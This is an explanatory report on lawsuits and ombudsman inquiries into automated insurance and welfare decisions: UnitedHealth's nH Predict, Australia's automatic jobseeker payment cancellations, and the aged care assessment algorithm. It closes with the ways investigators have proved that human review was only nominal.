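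## UnitedHealth, Humana and the prediction of nursing home stays

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families are suing over decisions to stop paying for nursing or rehabilitation that patients' own doctors said they still needed, whereas the Cigna dispute concerns bills for tests and treatments already received. The case began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 and centres on nH Predict, a computer tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. The plaintiffs allege that the estimate in practice decided when coverage ended. UnitedHealth says a doctor made every denial. No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced physicians, in this case or in a similar one against the insurer Humana.

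### What nH Predict estimates

Post-acute care is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Someone who has broken a hip may move from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. A patient who has improved enough to have therapy at home no longer qualifies, so the insurer has to keep checking the patient's condition.

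The company naviHealth has done this checking for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans since July 2019. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth took the name Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but the court papers mostly use the old name.

nH Predict compares a new patient with past ones. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, puts the number of patients in its database at about six million. The company describes the tool's output in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief filed in February with sworn statements from managers. The tool estimates the length of the stay, the amount of therapy, how much function the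 patient will regain, the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need afterwards. It also shows where similar patients went when they left.

Staff can use these estimates to plan a patient's discharge. If the patient will probably go home in two weeks, staff can arrange home care and order safety equipment now instead of on the last day.

These predictions are much less useful for deciding when a particular patient should leave. If the estimate is the median stay of similar patients, half of those patients stayed longer. A patient who catches an infection in the second week may need more time than anyone could have predicted on the first day. Also, if some past stays ended because an insurer stopped paying, an estimate based on them partly reflects earlier coverage decisions, not just how long people took to recover.

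### Two accounts of who decides

In its plan documents, UnitedHealth told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care and promised a written explanation of any refusal.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter writes that an algorithm "determined he was done", which the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

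The original suit concerned two patients who had died, and the case now covers eight patients. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) accuses UnitedHealth of relying on "rigid and unrealistic predictions for recovery". *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) explains this accusation more fully, and UnitedHealth answered the motion in its February brief.

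| | The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth states |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate does | It dictates when coverage ends, whatever the patient's condition | It helps staff plan the patient's discharge and set dates for reviewing the case |
| What coordinators do | They follow the estimate, because the company disciplines or dismisses those who depart from it | They may approve care but not deny it, and they set review dates using their own clinical judgment |
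| Who denies coverage | In effect the tool, because nobody makes a genuine individual assessment | A medical director in every case, applying Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool |

UnitedHealth counts about 2,000 nurses and therapists in the middle row. Of these, 460 handle requests for admission and 1,500 follow patients already in a facility. If they cannot establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training.

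The plaintiffs argue that their similar experiences point to a common cause. They say UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 8 days for one patient, 10 for another and 14 for a third, and that it ended Frank Perry's coverage four times, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. These figures show that coverage was often short, but they do not establish the cause. A better test would be to compare the date each patient's coverage ended with the date nH Predict had estimated.

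The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refused to authorise Perry's admission to a rehabilitation hospital, but the company says its records show that it approved the request. The plaintiffs' lawyers also write that UnitedHealth denied William Hull any post-acute care, although their own complaint describes three weeks of inpatient rehabilitation.

The company's account also has a weakness, because its lawyers' brief claims more than the sworn statement it cites. The brief says medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to refuse admission to a nursing home, citing a paragraph by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations. Druga says there only that naviHealth does not currently use the tool for admission requests. Druga adds that from 2019 the normal procedure was for staff to run an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a medical director. naviHealth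 stopped doing so in May 2023.

The obvious reason to run a report at that point is for the doctor to read it, although it could also have helped staff plan an approved stay. Druga does not say whether doctors saw the reports or why the practice ended. Elsewhere in the statement, Druga swears that naviHealth "does not use" the tool or its reports to deny care. The plaintiffs' denials date from 2022 to March 2024, so this present-tense statement may not cover them. A second sworn statement, by Andrea Vogler, who oversees the medical directors' training, does not mention nH Predict.

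### The 1 percent target

The strongest public evidence for the plaintiffs comes from STAT, a health and science news outlet. Its reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman published an investigation in November 2023 (Potter, 2023, *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care*). They had obtained internal documents and messages and interviewed former naviHealth employees, according to Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care*.

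InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that, according to the documents, managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. Potter dates the target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline.

For a single patient with an estimate of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. The target makes more sense as an average. If 100 patients had estimates totaling 2,000 days, their actual stays could exceed the estimates by no more than 20 days in total. If one of them needed an extra month, the group would miss the target unless others left earlier than estimated.

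The target is good evidence that managers wanted the estimates to influence how long patients stayed. If the estimates had been meant only to help staff order equipment and arrange home care, managers would have had reason to check their accuracy but little reason to tell staff to make stays match them. The target is weaker evidence about the doctors, because it applied to "clinical employees" and the published accounts do not show that medical directors had to meet it.

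A naviHealth spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to make coverage determinations, according to The Hospitalist. The February 2026 brief repeats that position. It does not discuss the 1 percent target, though UnitedHealth offered to produce documents showing that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or denied. Even if doctors' pay did not depend on their decisions, the coordinators who referred the cases could still have been under pressure to keep stays short.

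### Whether the doctor's decision is independent

UnitedHealth concedes that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. A prediction can therefore affect when a doctor considers ending coverage, even if the doctor never sees it.

Suppose nH Predict estimates 14 days for one patient and 24 for another, and each coordinator schedules a review two days before the estimated end. On day 12 both patients can walk a short distance with a frame, and doctors could reasonably disagree about whether either still needs daily skilled care. A doctor reviews the first patient's case that day and ends coverage. Nobody reviews the second patient's case until day 22, so that patient receives at least ten more days of care. The prediction affected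 who kept their coverage, even though the doctor decided independently.

The company can reasonably answer that someone has to choose the review dates, and that Medicare itself requires nursing homes to assess patients periodically. If the first patient no longer qualified on day 12, the early review took away nothing the patient was entitled to. Scheduling reviews by an estimate of when people usually recover is arguably more sensible than reviewing everyone on the same day.

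That answer depends on the doctor being right. Suppose doctors wrongly end coverage in 5 percent of their reviews of patients who still qualify. If the errors are independent, a patient who still qualifies at each of four reviews has about an 18.5 percent chance of wrongly losing coverage (1 − 0.95⁴). A tool that leads staff to refer patients earlier and more often would therefore increase the number of wrongful denials without changing how doctors decide cases.

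A coordinator cannot deny care but can decline to approve it, and the doctor sees only the cases that a coordinator has not approved. If coordinators have to meet a target based on the estimated length of stay, they have a reason to refer a patient to the doctor when the stay is about to exceed that estimate. UnitedHealth argued that records of how it judged coordinators' performance were irrelevant because only doctors make denials. Those records would be irrelevant only if the choice of which cases reach the doctors had no effect on the result.

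A doctor's review could still correct for all this. The doctor would need the patient's full records, enough time to read them and freedom to approve a stay longer than the estimate. Not knowing the estimate would also help, since people tend to defer to a computer's suggestion. In its sworn statements, UnitedHealth describes an "individualized review" of clinical information but does not say whether a doctor who reviews a continuing stay can see the nH Predict report, or how many cases each doctor handles. Outsiders know that there are 122 doctors but not their caseload, so they cannot work out how long a review takes. The leaked Cigna records allowed at least a rough estimate of review time at that company.

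### The Senate subcommittee's figures

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny post-acute care. According to the plaintiffs' motion, the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. For comparison, Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans as a whole denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for all types of care in 2023, or about 6 percent.

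The increase is large enough to need an explanation, but it does not measure the effect of nH Predict. Both sides in *Lokken* use "post-acute care" to cover inpatient rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals as well as nursing homes. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only for nursing homes, and Druga swears that the model contains no data from other settings. If the Senate figure uses the term as broadly, some of the additional denials may have come from hospitals where nobody used nH Predict. The denial rate for nursing homes alone would be a better test.

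The figure has other limits as evidence about the tool:

- The year 2019 is not a clean starting point. naviHealth began work for UnitedHealth that July, so the company was already using the tool for half the year.
- UnitedHealth points out that the Senate report also discusses other software, including an "auto authorization model" and a proposed tool for flagging denials that patients were likely to appeal. Any of these, or a stricter policy with no software behind it, could have affected the rate.
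- The plaintiffs treat the 22.7 percent as refusals of *continued* care. If it mainly counts requests for admission, it reveals little about why UnitedHealth stopped paying for patients already in a nursing home.

In a ruling on which documents UnitedHealth had to produce, a judge in the case wrote that the Senate report "confirmed" that the denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge was explaining why records from before and after 2019 were relevant, and did not find that the tool had caused the increase.

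The plaintiffs' best-known number is a 90 percent "error rate". They use that term for the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, so the number does not measure how often the tool was wrong.

### Why only the contract claims survived

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the whole case. On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of it, because the federal Medicare Act overrides state laws that deal with the same subject. The dismissed claims included those for unfair insurance practices and unfair competition. According to a summary by the law firm AGG, *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*, the plaintiffs relied on an earlier case that left some state rules on pharmacy benefits in force. Tunheim found that the Act leaves states less room to regulate coverage decisions.

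Two claims remained, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. The court could decide these by asking only whether UnitedHealth had kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The dismissed claims might have required it to consider whether patients were entitled to more care or whether a clinical judgment was reasonable, which are matters for Medicare's own system.

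The ruling made the main issue whether UnitedHealth kept its promise of human review. The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that they needed another week in a nursing home, and UnitedHealth could win even if many of its denials were medically wrong, provided that its staff and doctors really made them.

The two sides disagree about what that means. UnitedHealth's lawyers frame the question as whether physicians or nH Predict made the determinations. The plaintiffs challenge what they call a "chronic failure to conduct any legitimate individual medical necessity determination". If a doctor signed each denial after glancing at the estimate, UnitedHealth could say that a physician had decided, while the plaintiffs would say that the physician had only endorsed the tool's decision. In the Cigna case, a federal judge in California refused to accept that a medical director's click would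 satisfy a similar promise. His ruling does not bind the court in Minnesota, and UnitedHealth claims that its doctors do far more than click.

The wording of UnitedHealth's promise may help the company, because it mentions "clinical services staff" as well as physicians. It covers both a nurse who chooses a review date and a doctor who then ends coverage, so the plaintiffs need evidence that neither exercised real judgment.

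In March 2025 UnitedHealth asked for permission to seek reconsideration, arguing that the remaining claims would still force the court to apply Medicare rules. Tunheim refused in June but clarified that the plaintiffs could rely only on breaches of the plan documents.

### The documents UnitedHealth must hand over

The case then moved to discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. UnitedHealth proposed to first limit discovery to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs' nursing home stays. It would then have asked the court to rule on their claims before the plaintiffs could examine how it treated everyone else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected this plan in September 2025.

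By early February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents. About 1,500 of them were the plaintiffs' own records or materials on training and policy, and the rest came mainly from searches of selected employees' files. The plaintiffs asked for more, and on 9 March Elkins granted much of their request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

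| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Nursing home policies and training since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals and use, and the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
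| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into AI or nH Predict in post-acute care | Records of internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff | Performance, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Reviews of nH Predict by the company's AI Review Board, and the members' names | |

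The staff records may matter most, since they could show whether coordinators lost pay or their jobs because patients stayed longer than predicted. If managers never disciplined anyone for this, a central allegation would be much weaker. Elkins called the documents about coordinators "directly relevant" and rejected the company's argument that only the doctors' records mattered.

Without the source code and data, the plaintiffs' experts cannot rebuild the model and test whether its estimates were sound. That would be a serious handicap in a case about the tool's accuracy, but it matters less here because the remaining claims concern who made the decisions. Even without knowing how the software calculated its estimates, the plaintiffs can compare the estimates in patients' reports with the dates coverage ended.

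UnitedHealth also won the argument over rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. Druga had sworn that naviHealth did not use nH Predict for them, and the plaintiffs had no contrary evidence. Elkins treated the point as established when deciding which documents were relevant, but wrote that the main dispute, whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage determinations, was a question for later in the case.

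When coverage of a nursing home stay is about to end, the facility gives the patient a standard notice. UnitedHealth says that patients receive a detailed explanation only if they appeal, and that federal regulators control the contents of both documents. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before learning the full reasons for the decision. UnitedHealth had identified the doctors who issued these decisions only in the named plaintiffs' cases, and Elkins ruled in the same order that this was not enough.

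### The lawsuit since March 2026

UnitedHealth originally had until 30 March to produce the documents. The court moved the deadline to 29 April after the company cited the volume and complexity of records covering nearly a decade, as Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May the court granted the company a further extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose (*Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

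The public has so far learned little from these documents. Georgetown Law's list of filings includes a July order on a request to keep material under seal, so some of the evidence may remain confidential for now.

The main public dispute since then has been about money. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they would not have paid the same premiums if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. This argument fits the February 2025 ruling, because the court could calculate an overpayment without deciding whether each patient had needed more care. The plaintiffs also leave open the alternative of seeking compensation for the breaches themselves.

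UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. Under this doctrine, courts generally refuse to award damages that would change a price accepted by a regulator. The company argues that the doctrine covers its premiums because Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to the federal government. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known about their theory since 2023 and had raised the defence more than a year after the deadline. They also argued that they would need new evidence about what the company had told regulators. If UnitedHealth never disclosed its use of nH Predict, the plaintiffs could argue that no regulator had approved a price for that kind of review.

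Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, without ruling on whether it would succeed, and UnitedHealth filed its revised answer three days later. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The case has taken a long time for people of this age. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), only two of the eight patients, Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner, are still suing in their own names. Estates, executors or a trustee represent the others.

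The plaintiffs still need the court's permission to represent a wider group, which they define as members denied benefits "due to Defendants' use of nH Predict" since November 2019. To decide who belongs to the group, the court would need to know which denials nH Predict caused, and UnitedHealth says the tool caused none. Evidence that staff had to follow a single policy would make this problem easier to solve, which is another reason the coordinators' records matter.

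Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, summarised the case on 29 September because social media posts were presenting it as breaking news. He pointed out that it was almost three years old and had survived a major challenge. Georgetown Law's list, which runs to 18 September, shows no decision on the wider group or on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), both sides had declined to let a magistrate judge try the case, which was then the only way to get a fixed trial date.

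### Barrows v. Humana

naviHealth did not work only for UnitedHealth. It also served Humana, which Potter describes as the second-largest company in private Medicare. *Barrows v. Humana*, a proposed class action that began in a federal court in Kentucky in December 2023, concerns the same tool. The plaintiffs are the estate of JoAnne Barrows and four other people, Susan Hagood, Sharon Merkley, Lorainne Kohl and Dolly Balini. They allege that Humana used nH Predict in place of doctors.

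Humana filed its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) on 12 September 2025. In an answer, a defendant admits or denies each allegation and lists its legal defences.

UnitedHealth and Humana shared a tool but did not necessarily use it in the same way, although Potter calls the facts of the two cases "nearly identical". Humana made its own promises to its members, and its staff may have had different instructions for using the estimates. Proof that UnitedHealth disciplined coordinators for departing from nH Predict would not establish that Humana did. UnitedHealth's sworn statements about its 122 medical directors also do not show who reviewed the cases of Humana's members.

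The evidence in *Lokken* may still reveal something about how naviHealth worked for other insurers. UnitedHealth objected to producing documents from before July 2019 because they would concern naviHealth's other customers, which it did not name. But Elkins ordered it to produce records going back to 2017.

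## Australian benefit and care systems after Robodebt

For a year after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, Australia kept cancelling some jobseekers' payments without a judgment that the law required an official to make. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has found these cancellations unlawful. In November 2025, Australia introduced a home care assessment that covers far more people than the cancellations affected, and the law bars assessors from changing the result.

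### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Jobseekers on income support have to attend appointments, apply for a minimum number of jobs and complete other tasks. For most of them, a contracted company called an employment services provider sets these tasks. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who fail to complete them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that took over from the department behind Robodebt, decides on reductions and cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the usual path to a cancellation:

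1. A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone.
2. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the jobseeker to check whether the tasks are suitable. After the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. A jobseeker it considers capable of the tasks enters the Penalty Zone, and one it considers incapable returns to the Green Zone.
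3. In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'.
4. The third failure leads to cancellation. The jobseeker receives nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

A jobseeker leaves the Warning Zone after six months of full compliance and the Penalty Zone after three. Several people should have looked at the jobseeker's situation before a payment ended, whereas Robodebt's online system could issue a debt before anyone had opened the file.

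### The question nobody asked

Until April 2022, the statute used the word "must", so an official who found no reasonable excuse for the failure had to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed the word to "may", and the official also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

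Suppose the same jobseeker had overslept, and this was his third failure in the Penalty Zone. Oversleeping is unlikely to count as a reasonable excuse, so under the old wording he would have lost his payment for four weeks. Under the new wording, an official could decide that this was too harsh for arriving a few hours late.

In practice he would still have lost the payment. Once an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment automatically, as it had before 2022. The Ombudsman found that the system constrained officials from using their discretion over cancellation, and that officials did not consider using it either. A person had examined every case, but only to decide whether there was a reasonable excuse, although the law now also required a decision on whether to cancel.

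The department told the Ombudsman it had intended the amendment to "better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had not planned to change any process. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said they had never designed that wording to support automated decisions.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when it saw a draft of the bill, asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss this and other points was "critically important". After the meeting, the department wrote that existing processes would stay the same, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Both agencies later checked the quality of decisions, but they assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a file would have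 passed if an official had correctly found no reasonable excuse. Officials in this case assumed that the process could stay the same after the law changed, whereas under Robodebt they had insisted that nothing had changed when the process had.

### A ten-month delay and partial repayment

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission's report, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received draft advice in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing it. The Ombudsman thought the department knew enough from the draft to act well before July, and concluded that it had chosen to pass the risk to jobseekers "rather than assuming the risk for itself".

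The department briefed the Ombudsman's staff and the welfare council ACOSS on 27 November. ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), a letter to the minister, put the number of people affected at up to 1,000. The final count was 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 percent of them, but an average of only 16 percent of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, that an official with discretion might have taken into account.

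The Ombudsman's office made no finding on legality in its 2017 Robodebt report. In August 2025 it said that the cancellations were "not lawful". The department accepted all the recommendations and acknowledged that it had not sufficiently translated the law into its decisions and computer system.

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. That is close to four weeks of jobseeker payment at the lowest rate, A$715.10 a fortnight, so the money probably covered little more than the lost benefit. The Ombudsman's second report, published that month, found this approach unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused. In October 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations began inviting claims for both financial and non-financial losses.

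The figure of 964 covers only one kind of penalty. It leaves out people who lost one or two weeks' payment under the same provision, which the department did not pause until March 2025. It also leaves out people whose payments were cancelled under another rule because they did not reconnect with the service within four weeks. In discussing concerns about that rule, the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites, without endorsing, an analysis reported by The Guardian that put the number of people whose payments were cancelled illegally at more than 300,000.

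In 2022, Parliament had also asked for a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fairness, transparency and freedom from bias. The department drafted one but postponed it after the Royal Commission's report, saying it wanted the framework to be consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. It was still a draft in October 2026.

The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government has since set aside A$44 million in a mid-year budget update, largely for more "human decision-makers" who would consider individual circumstances. The Ombudsman found that providers gave Services Australia too little information to assess jobseekers properly, so the new staff will need better information than their predecessors had.

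On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect and suspensions for refusing work. It expects to resume the other paused penalties in early 2027.

### How answers become a level of home care

On the same day, the Ombudsman published a report on the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses to decide how much home care older people receive. Since 1 November 2025, the tool has set funding for the Support at Home programme.

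An assessor asks the older person about their health, mobility and circumstances. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), the assessor can enter the answers online, in an app or on paper first. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support, and another sets the person's priority. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the department says the tool follows fixed rules and is not artificial intelligence.

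Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts estimated how much support people with different answers would need. The tool combines 11 tests, each of which is sometimes wrong. If each test gave 5 percent of people a wrong score, and the errors were independent, about 43 percent of people would have at least one wrong score (1 − 0.95¹¹). Many of those errors would be too small to change the funding level, but nobody has studied how well the combined result predicts the care people turn out to need.

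Even accurate answers can leave out relevant facts. Two widowers might give identical answers about walking, washing and memory, though one depends on a daughter next door who is about to move overseas. The assessor can write this down, but if no scored question covers it, both men will receive the same funding.

A second person, the assessment delegate, then makes the formal decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) lets non-clinical delegates decide only on entry-level help, equipment and home modifications, so a clinical delegate decides on the higher levels. The clinical delegate is qualified to spot a poor result but cannot replace it. In October 2025 emails headed "Dot points on override", which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) later released, staff explained that delegates must set the level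 according to the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules.

### The override that disappeared

Assessors had expected to make the final decision. HelloCare reports that official guidance in May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's result, but by the November launch it told them not to adjust it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The government delivered that budget in May 2024. If both accounts are right, the department was still offering assessors an override a year after the decision to remove it.

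The consultant Lynda Henderson, who now receives home care herself, belonged to a working group on the tool's design. According to HelloCare (2026), she said the group had intended to include assessors' notes and adjustments.

In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Rae replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He said in a radio interview that the assessor was "always a human being" and that the computer only applied the rules, after which a delegate "signs off" (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive*). This describes the steps correctly, but a listener might well assume that the delegate can also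 refuse to sign off.

The government has a serious argument for fixed rules. Funding is limited, and two people with the same needs should not receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. An assessor who has just met a frail person at home has good reason to recommend more help and does not have to find the money for it. Minister Rae said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that under the old arrangements some people had waited ten months for an assessment while about A$4 billion went unspent. Long waits are a good reason to replace a slow process, but not to prevent a trained assessor from correcting the result of a completed assessment. The government could limit overly generous overrides by requiring written reasons for each one and checking a sample.

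The department has also blamed poor results on what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". Some errors must come from wrong answers, and a review can correct those. But if an assessor has answered every question accurately and still gets a poor result, they can change it only by entering false answers.

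### What the 2026 inquiries found

People can ask for a review of their result, and Rae said in March that about 800 had done so. Liao, writing for the Aged Care Guide website, gives outcomes for 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Person had no standing to ask | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. This rate covers only people who asked for a review, and the table does not separate changes that corrected an assessor's answers from those that concerned how the tool had used those answers.

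In April, the Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight essential. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, had not adequately explained how answers produce results, and had failed to comply with the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions.

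The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so its findings cannot be used to determine how many people received too little care.

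The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. HelloCare (2026) reports that a bill introduced in June by opposition senator Anne Ruston would restore delegates' power to override results. In late November, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law to do the same, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

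The government prefers a narrower exception. In a second *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), published by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, Rae said in July that an assessment organisation would be able to refer a case to the head of the department if it thought the tool had not catered for someone's needs. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. This would restore human judgment in some cases, but an assessor would still have to persuade someone in Canberra who had not met the older person. The department published information about the classification algorithm in October. An independent review of the tool is due to report in the first half of 2027.

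### Why the two systems need different remedies

| | Jobseeker cancellations, 2022 to 2024 | Home care funding since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What a person decided | Whether there was a reasonable excuse | How to answer the tool's questions |
| What the computer then did | Cancelled the payment | Set the funding level |
| What the law said about the result | An official "may" cancel | The delegate must follow the rules |

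The employment department can fix its system without a new statute. It has to make the software wait for a second decision and train officials to make that decision. The health department cannot just add an override, because a delegate who used it would depart from the rules that the Aged Care Act requires them to follow. The government or Parliament has to change the law first.

The legal difference also affects what people can claim. Jobseekers could seek compensation because the agencies had acted unlawfully, but an older person who receives too little help under a correctly applied rule cannot point to a comparable error, even if the assessor could clearly see the problem.

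A government could also wrongly close the gap between law and software by removing discretion from the law. If Parliament had left the word "must" in the statute in 2022, the 964 jobseekers would still have lost their payments without anyone considering whether the penalty was too harsh, but the Ombudsman could not have reported a failure to exercise discretion.

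## How nominal review can be detected and proved

The rules for Australia's home care assessments show that the delegate may not change the computer's result. Proof is rarely this easy to find, because most laws and contracts let the reviewer disagree. Evidence of whether the reviewer had the time, information and freedom to do so is usually in the agency's or insurer's own files. Journalists, officials and lawyers have gained access to those files in different ways, none of which gave a complete picture.

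### Routes to the evidence

| Route | What it can reach | What it misses | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint patterns | Errors that many people share | People who never complain | Robodebt: about five months from the online launch to the wave of complaints |
| Leaked records and former staff | Counts, targets and instructions meant for insiders | Anything the source lacked or left out | Cigna: more than ten years from the adoption of PxDx to publication |
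| Freedom-of-information requests | Documents of public bodies | Private insurers and exempt papers | Michigan: at least three years from the launch of MiDAS |
| Auditors | Records across a whole programme | The claimant's side of each case | Michigan: 28 months from launch to the first critical audit |
| An ombudsman's file access | Internal files and officials' explanations | Anything officials withhold | CAF 11: 18 months from complaint to report |
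| Tribunal decisions | The evidence behind one decision | Cases nobody appeals | Robodebt: eight months from the online launch to a ruling, which stayed private |
| Legislators' inquiries | Data from several companies at once | Most individual files | US Senate: about 18 months from start to report |
| Discovery | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Matters outside the legal claims | UnitedHealth: three years so far, with little yet public |

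Complaints worked quickly in Australia because recipients knew what they had earned. But a Cigna patient received an ordinary letter with a doctor's signature and could not tell how long the doctor spent on the claim. Regulators went back to old complaints after journalists described the process, and Washington's insurance commissioner told ProPublica that it "might be the tip of the iceberg".

A leak can reveal a number that no outsider would have thought to request, such as each doctor's monthly count of denials. But the people who supply it take a risk. Two former Cigna doctors who spoke to ProPublica stayed anonymous because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements, and a former executive did so because he still worked with insurers. Readers therefore cannot judge these witnesses' motives. A single leak can also look like several sources when others repeat it, as lawsuits and a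 judge's ruling did with Cigna's 1.2-second average.

Reporters take a legal risk too. In May 2025 The Guardian reported that UnitedHealth had secretly paid nursing homes bonuses for reducing hospital transfers. The article was not about automated denials. Its evidence included confidential company and patient records, interviews with employees and two whistleblowers' declarations. Two weeks later UnitedHealth sued for defamation in Delaware over 12 statements. Judge Scott (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion*, dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. The judge found the description of the bonuses substantially true, partly because the company's complaint acknowledged that it paid them and that the contract details might not be public. The ruling did not decide whether the bonuses had harmed patients. The newspaper won without a trial, but the case lasted more than 13 months, and a small newsroom might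 not be able to afford such a long defence.

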